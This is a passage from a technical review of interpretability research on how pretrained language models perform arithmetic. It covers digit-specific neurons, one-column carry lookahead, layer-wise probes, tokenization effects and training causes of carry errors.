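They gave each MLP neuron a score for how well its activity distinguishes the digit pairs in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may belong to the units column, because all three have 7 + 1 there. They then copied the activity of one column's neurons from one question into another. When they copied the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into the run on 347 + 231 = 578, the model answered 573.

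The swap often failed, however. The table shows how often it changed exactly the intended digit in addition:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These results use the score threshold that worked best in each case. The digit columns also aren't fully separate. Swapping the units neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but the probability of an answer with both the units and the tens digit from the other question also rose by 11 points.

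The experiments show that a model can handle digits separately even if it reads and writes each number as a single token. Addition and subtraction mostly use different neurons for this. In Llama 3 8B, the two operations shared about 20% of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer for the units and hundreds digits, and 9% for the tens digit.

### Looking one column ahead

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, so they face the same difficulty as the small adders that write the highest digit first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) trained linear probes on the internal state of both models just before they wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. The probes predicted the answer's tens digit fairly well but got the units digit right less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

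They conclude that the models look only one column ahead. For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so the hundreds get a carry and the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry depends on the units. The model doesn't use the units when it predicts the first digit, so it has to guess between 3 and 4. Even the one-layer adder that Quirke and Barez analyzed looks further ahead, since it can follow a carry through one column that sums to 9.

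To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums. Both models usually got the hundreds digit right when the tens digits didn't sum to 9. They had trouble when the tens digits did sum to 9, both with a carry from the units (246 + 155 = 401) and without one (256 + 142 = 398).

The researchers also calculated that a model using this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma got 97.1% right without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral got 94.6% and 97.5%. But the calculated figure is too high for random digits, because it treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 digit pairs sum to 9, so the rule would be right only 95% of the time. Gemma did better than that. Its error rates imply that it got at least 71% of the uncertain cases right without an example and 80% with one, so it must have had some information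 about the units.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a possible explanation for this. It describes the carry inside a language model as a continuous quantity that the model rounds imprecisely. In 147 + 255, the last two digits of each number add up to 102, or 1.02 hundreds, which is barely enough for a carry. On this view, 149 + 250 should be harder than 141 + 250, because 99 is closer than 91 to the threshold of 100. A rule based only on the tens digits would treat the two sums alike, since those digits add up to 9 in both.

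Adding more numbers makes a one-column rule much less reliable. With four numbers, the carry from the units can range from 0 to 3, so it can affect the hundreds whenever the total of the tens digits ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits total 28, and the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. With random digits, this uncertainty arises in 10% of sums of two numbers, 30% of sums of four and 90% of sums of eleven.

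Baeumel and colleagues tested sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers. Accuracy fell steeply as the sums included more numbers, and they report that the decline matches their rule. It also fell for Llama 3 8B, although that model writes up to three digits at once.

### The order of the steps

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, studied the layer at which each kind of information becomes readable. The main model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, was trained to follow instructions and got 97.3% of sums with one to six digits right. Yan trained a separate linear probe for each of the model's 32 layers and also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into token scores as if it came from the last layer.

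| Information | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Form of the question (a + b, b + a or a + a) | Nearly 100% readable by layer 14 |
| Carries out of the units, tens and hundreds | Rises from layer 14, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, out of ten neighbouring candidates | Rises sharply around layer 16, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | Most readable after layer 28 |
| Correct answer has the highest score | First happens between layers 23 and 31 |

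Yan takes this order as evidence that the model calculates the answer instead of remembering it. But the probes don't show that the model uses any of this information. Carries become readable at about the same layers as the sum, so they could be a by-product of a sum that the model worked out in another way. The test for the sum was also easier than identifying the whole number, because the candidates were ranges such as 500 to 509 and the probe only had to identify the last digit.

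The timing agrees with the other studies. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from layer 16 onward, and Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues changed single digits by swapping neurons in layers 15 to 24. In GPT-J, the answer becomes readable at layer 17, within the layers where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model constructs the sum.

### Do the accounts contradict each other?

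The studies cover different sums, and few of them examine carries:

| Account | Numbers | Form of the answer | Carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | 0 to 300 | One token | Included, not studied separately |
| Helix | 0 to 99 | One token | Included, not studied separately |
| Two paths | 36 + 59 | One token | One example |
| Separate digits | Three digits | One token, except in Gemma 2 | None in the main experiments |
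| One-column lookahead | 2 to 11 numbers of three digits | One digit per token, except in Llama 3 | Main subject |
| Order of steps | Mostly two or three digits | One token | Probes only |

The helix and the bag of heuristics conflict most directly, because both are meant to explain addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 10 is active for results with a certain last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a digit pattern. A neuron that responds to the line and the circle with period 100 could be active over a range. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the line and the four circles, the model kept about 75% of its original performance.

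The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts still disagree about whether the model represents the sum before it chooses an answer. In the helix account, the model first builds one representation of the sum, which later layers use. In the bag-of-heuristics account, many rules independently support possible answers. The patching results favour an intermediate sum in GPT-J, at least for numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves like those in the helix only part of the mechanism. Their rules also cover multiplication and division, where the helix works less well or where Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test it fully.

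The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the helix well. The short periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit, while the line and the long period give the approximate size. The resemblance is only suggestive, because none of these studies tested both accounts on the same model.

Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, while the digit groups in Llama 3 8B take up about 60%. The figures measure different things because Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, whereas Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues selected them by how well they distinguish digit pairs, which a neuron can do without affecting the answer. A rule such as "the result ends in 8" could also belong to the group for the units digit. The main difference between the two accounts would then be how organised the rules are.

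One-column lookahead helps a model predict a carry before it writes the later digits, a different problem from the one the other accounts address. A model that writes 402 as one token doesn't have to choose the 4 first, so it can use all its layers to compute the whole answer before writing anything. The problem returns when a sum is too long for one token, because the first token may depend on a carry from the digits in the next. Small adders can resolve such carries over many columns, but none of these studies found a circuit that does this in a pretrained model.

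### Carries in newer models and in written reasoning

These models are old by the standards of the field, since GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 3 from 2024. The evidence on some later models comes from their answers, not their internals. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding two numbers and found that accuracy fell considerably as the numbers got longer. Misaligned digits and carry mistakes explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

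The misalignments were often related to how the models split numbers into tokens. The carry mistakes looked mostly like independent random failures. A strict one-column lookahead would cause mistakes mainly next to columns that sum to 9, so it may not describe these models, although the mechanism can't be identified from a pattern of errors.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, examined the internals of a newer model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, as it added two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Its developers published a version from each of three successive training stages after pretraining: first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model can write out its reasoning, so it can put a carry into words and read it later.

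Linear probes could read the carries from the internal state about equally well after the first and last stages, but changing the carries was much harder. Dalton chose pairs of sums in which a different incoming carry should change only one answer digit, then tried to transfer the carry from one sum to the other. A method that learns which part of the state to swap gave exactly the expected answer for 1 of 64 pairs after the first stage and 8 of 64 after the last. Ordinary activation patching never gave the expected answer. Either the carry has a more complicated form than these methods assume, or the interventions were made in the wrong places.

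Dalton argues that earlier work has the same gap. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues say that sums with carries use the same digit circuits, but according to Dalton, patching those circuits didn't update the carries properly. When changing a digit changes the carry, a circuit for addition should pass on the new carry. Dalton knows of no published circuit in a pretrained language model that does this while leaving the rest of the calculation intact.

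The training stages differed more in how useful their written reasoning was. Dalton gave each version the reasoning written by the others and asked for the final answer. All three versions were more accurate with the final version's reasoning than with that of the earlier ones. Writing out its steps also raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. This comparison includes only the 291 of 384 problems for which the model finished its answer both with and without written steps.

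Dalton tested whether the model relies on the carries it writes down by blocking its attention to parts of the reasoning while it continued the calculation. Blocking only the statement that uses a carry, such as "the hundreds place is 2+4+1", did little more harm than blocking a random statement, apparently because the model could recover the carry from the statement before it. When Dalton blocked both statements, the final version of the model changed the digit calculated from the carry more often than when two random statements were blocked. The result for the version from the first stage was too uncertain to show whether it did the same.

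This suggests that the final version uses written carries but doesn't depend on any single mention of them. But blocking both statements also changed other digits and affected whether the model finished its answer, so losing the carry may not be the only cause.

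## Why does broad pretraining produce different mechanisms?

The small adders and the pretrained language models have the same basic architecture, but only the small ones have a known circuit for long carry chains. Apart from size, the two kinds of model differ in how they split numbers into tokens, which sums appear in their training data, how much those sums count towards the loss, and how they keep track of a digit's place. Any of these differences could be the cause. Few experiments change only one of them, and even fewer then examine the model's internals.

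### Tokens that cut across columns

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, split numbers into tokens of up to three digits, starting from the left. In 8302080 + 3529456, the two numbers become 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, while the answer, 11831536, becomes 118, 315, 36. The first tokens of the two numbers add up to 1182, which has four digits, so the model has to write 118 and leave the fourth digit for its next token.

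Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas to group digits into tokens from the right, as in 8,302,080. Each token then covers the same place values in both numbers and in the answer. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Each figure comes from only 90 sums, but two controls support the grouping explanation. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the gain doesn't depend on commas being familiar. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged didn't help, which rules out extra computation as the cause.

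A larger test on GPT-3.5 used 1,300 sums. With digits grouped into tokens from the left, as usual, the model got 94% of sums right when the answer was as long as the longer number, but only 8% when a final carry made the answer longer. When it got these longer answers wrong, it almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit comes from the last column of the longer number's first token, but the model has to write it at the start of a new token. Most sums in the 94% group had numbers of different lengths, whose tokens don't line up with each other, yet the model still got most of them right. The harm from grouping from the left therefore came mainly from a mismatch between the question's tokens and the answer's.

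With either grouping, nearly all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of an answer token, the digit that receives a carry from the token the model hasn't written yet.

GPT-3.5 could regroup digits if it wrote them out. When it first repeated the question with commas, it did nearly as well as when the question already had them. Using commas only in the answer helped less. The accuracy gap between groupings was smaller in GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, and a trace of it remains in GPT-5, which also groups from the left. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three, where grouping from the left and from the right give the same tokens.

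These experiments change how a finished model reads numbers, so they can't show whether the grouping shaped what it learned. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares number formats by training small GPT-2-type models on web text and 30 million examples of each number task. Of the two formats that split a number into several tokens, one token per digit worked better, though it needs the most tokens.

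*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) compares four-layer models trained from scratch on three-digit sums, using either one token per digit or one token per number. Varying the question and answer formats separately showed that most of the effect of tokenization comes from the answer format. But no answer digit in these sums depends on a later one, so the comparison leaves out the carries that matter here.

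Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, as the small adders do, and they still seem to look only about one column ahead.

### Carry chains in the training data

Quirke and colleagues enriched their training data with long carry chains, but a language model's pretraining data is not enriched this way. Long chains are rare even in random sums, and sums in ordinary text are probably shorter. Satariyan and colleagues argue that the training data of large pretrained models never required them to learn a systematic carry. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of other people's findings rather than a result of their own experiments.

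Suitable data also isn't enough by itself. Satariyan and colleagues' multiplier without spaces and the one-layer adders both failed, even though they were trained on extra examples with carries.

Two results weakly suggest that the rarity of long carry chains is not the main cause of pretrained models' errors. Singh and Strouse found no clear link between GPT-3.5's accuracy and the number of carries in a sum, after excluding sums with longer answers. But a sum can have many carries without a long chain. Bie and colleagues found that carry mistakes look like independent failures in columns whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. A model that had never learned long chains should fail on them much more often than elsewhere, but random sums contain few long chains, so this pattern could be hard to see.

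### A small share of the loss

A language model trains to predict every token of its text, and few of those tokens are answers to sums. Suppose one token in 10,000 is an answer digit and an approximate rule gets 95% of these digits right. Learning the exact rule would then improve only one prediction in 200,000. The one-layer adder was under much stronger training pressure to extend its rule, but it still didn't do so.

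The gradual build-up of narrow rules in Pythia-6.9B fits this argument, but it doesn't show what the model would have learned if arithmetic had carried more weight in training. Lee and colleagues came closer to testing this when they trained a small model on a mixture of sums and Shakespeare's plays. The model learned to add almost perfectly when the prompt included an example, so including text in the training data doesn't by itself prevent accurate addition. The basic mixture contained about 1.1 million tokens of text, 120,000 of plain sums and 814,000 of sums with detailed written steps. Because arithmetic made up almost half of the tokens, we can infer little from this experiment about models trained on a tiny share of arithmetic.

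The example in the prompt may mainly indicate what kind of text comes next. In a model trained only on addition, example sums with wrong answers helped almost as much as correct ones.

Training one model on several tasks can improve its accuracy on some of them. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on five kinds of calculation, it was more accurate than models trained on one task each at addition (88% versus 84%) and multiplication (14% versus 5%), but less accurate at subtraction (73% versus 80%).

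Reinforcement learning after pretraining changes the objective by rewarding the model for a correct final answer. Dalton's comparison of Olmo-3's training stages can't isolate the effect of this change, because every stage included a lot of mathematics.

### Positions that don't mark decimal places

Quirke and colleagues' adders don't need special labels for the columns because all the questions for a given model have the same number of digits, so the tens digits are always in the same two positions. In ordinary text, a number can start anywhere and have any length.

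*IGC* (2025) shows this difficulty in Llama 3.1 8B, which also groups digits in threes from the left. The project added a calculator module that has to extract the numbers from the model. The module worked when it aligned digits from the left, but training often failed when it aligned them from the right, as column addition requires, because the token that contains a given digit then depends on the number's length.

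With single-digit tokens, digits are no longer grouped, but the model still has to count places. Bie and colleagues found that most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors come from misaligning the numbers, usually by one digit. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o are more often off by three digits. Bie and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization, which suggests that each model tends to slip by one token. These errors arise before the model computes any carry.

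This fits the experiments with small transformers, which often fail on numbers longer than those in their training data unless something marks each digit's column. But language models are trained on numbers of many lengths, so the two cases differ.

### Teaching exact arithmetic to a pretrained model

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sums twice, once from random weights and once from its pretrained weights, and the pretrained version did better. This suggests that pretraining does not leave a model unable to learn exact addition. Putting spaces between the digits, so that each became its own token, also affected performance.

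They then trained three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,000 sums in different formats:

| Model | Before | Plain | Reversed | Brief written steps | Detailed written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci (largest) | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Curie | 0% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Ada (smallest) | 0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

With detailed steps, model size hardly mattered. But for subtraction, brief steps lowered Davinci's accuracy to 15%, compared with 85% for plain answers. A test with small models supports the idea that a model first has to unlearn a familiar notation. Models that had learned three-digit sums in one format learned four-digit sums fastest in the same format, and switching was hardest for those that had started with detailed steps. The experiment shows that a learned format can persist, but it doesn't show whether an internal mechanism persists too.

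Deng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a pretrained model can learn to calculate internally. They took the smallest pretrained GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and trained it on 808,000 products for each number length:

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
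| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The models in the last row write no steps when tested. For products of two 11-digit numbers, the model could drop some of its steps but not all. With some steps dropped, it got over 70% of products right and answered four times as fast as with every step.

The model in the first row had arithmetic as its only task during this training, yet it still failed on long products. Giving arithmetic a larger share of the loss is therefore not enough for the model to learn multiplication. It also needed guidance towards useful intermediate results, as Bai and colleagues' small multipliers did. No one has traced the circuits of the successful or failed GPT-2 models, so we don't know whether the successful ones gather partial products as the small multiplier does.

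In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models, with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters, on five kinds of mathematical task, including adding and subtracting numbers up to 500. At each stage, they estimated how much every connection between components affected the answer and kept the most important 5% as the model's circuit. As Pythia-1.4B improved, the components in its circuit changed relatively little, while the connections changed two to three times as much, mostly in the middle layers.

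This suggests that further training rewires parts the model already has, but it doesn't show that the model switches from approximate rules to exact column-by-column arithmetic. To find the circuit for addition and subtraction, Wang and colleagues compared each question with a version that used a different operation, such as minus instead of plus. This method picks out connections that help the model distinguish the two operations, which may not be the ones that handle carries. The numbers also only went up to 500, which leaves little room for long chains of carries.

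### How well do current models calculate without tools?

Bie and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for only the answer. Without a code tool, most models already made some errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, though it sometimes didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

Small error rates add up in long sums. About 19% of the columns in a random long sum have a total of 9 or 10. If a model got the carry wrong in 1% of these columns and made no other mistakes, it would get only about 83% of 100-digit sums right.

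Multiplication becomes difficult with far fewer digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers can multiply three-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy without written reasoning, but even frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers this way. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested much smaller models that also had to answer directly. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit multiplications right, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%.

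There is less recent evidence on written steps. In Dalton's study, steps helped the final version of Olmo-3 only modestly with sums, but they can help much more with products. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that written steps raised GPT-4's accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers from 4% to 77%, but with nine-digit numbers it got none right with or without steps. The best models of late 2026 may do better on all of these tests.

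### How sharp is the contrast?

Training only on arithmetic doesn't guarantee an exact method. The one-layer adder learned a rule that fails on long carry chains. Several pretrained models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, so their methods are more organized than a collection of unrelated guesses.

Circular codes for digits also appear in both settings. Bai and colleagues' small multiplier arranges the even and odd digits in two pentagons, and GPT-J's helix contains circles. The errors that Bolton and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-2B hint at a similar code. When the tens digit of a product was wrong, it was still correctly even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The model would then have found the right pentagon but the wrong corner. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one, as in Satariyan and colleagues' small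 multiplier.

The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, so the link to a circular code is a hypothesis.

Models with these similarities can still use different methods. A model can represent digits on a circle and keep its columns apart, yet be unable to pass a carry through five columns. So far, researchers have shown that ability only in small models, through Quirke and colleagues' patching experiments.

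The reply is sound, but the choice of experiments explains part of the gap. Most studies of pretrained models use problems with single-token answers or sums without carries, so they couldn't have found a circuit for long chains of carries. GPT-4 got 89 of 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers right when the numbers were written with commas, so it may have a better carry mechanism than anyone has traced.

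### Which causes remain untested?

Singh and Strouse call for a "gold experiment" on tokenization, in which the same architecture learns from the same text with different number tokens. The small GPT-2-type models come close, but the published comparison is of accuracy, so someone would still have to check whether a different format produces a different carry circuit.

There is even less evidence for the other three causes. To test the role of the data, researchers could add sums with long carry chains to ordinary pretraining text while keeping the total amount of arithmetic constant. To test the objective, they could keep the same mix of sums but lower their share of the training data from the half used by Lee and colleagues to a fraction of a percent. To test positions, they could train a model on ordinary text with labels for decimal places. McLeish and colleagues have tried these labels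 only on models trained without ordinary text.

A comparison would also need to control for model size. Large models can store thousands of narrow rules that wouldn't fit in a two-layer adder, so they might rely on such rules even if they had the same tokens, data, loss and positions as the small models.
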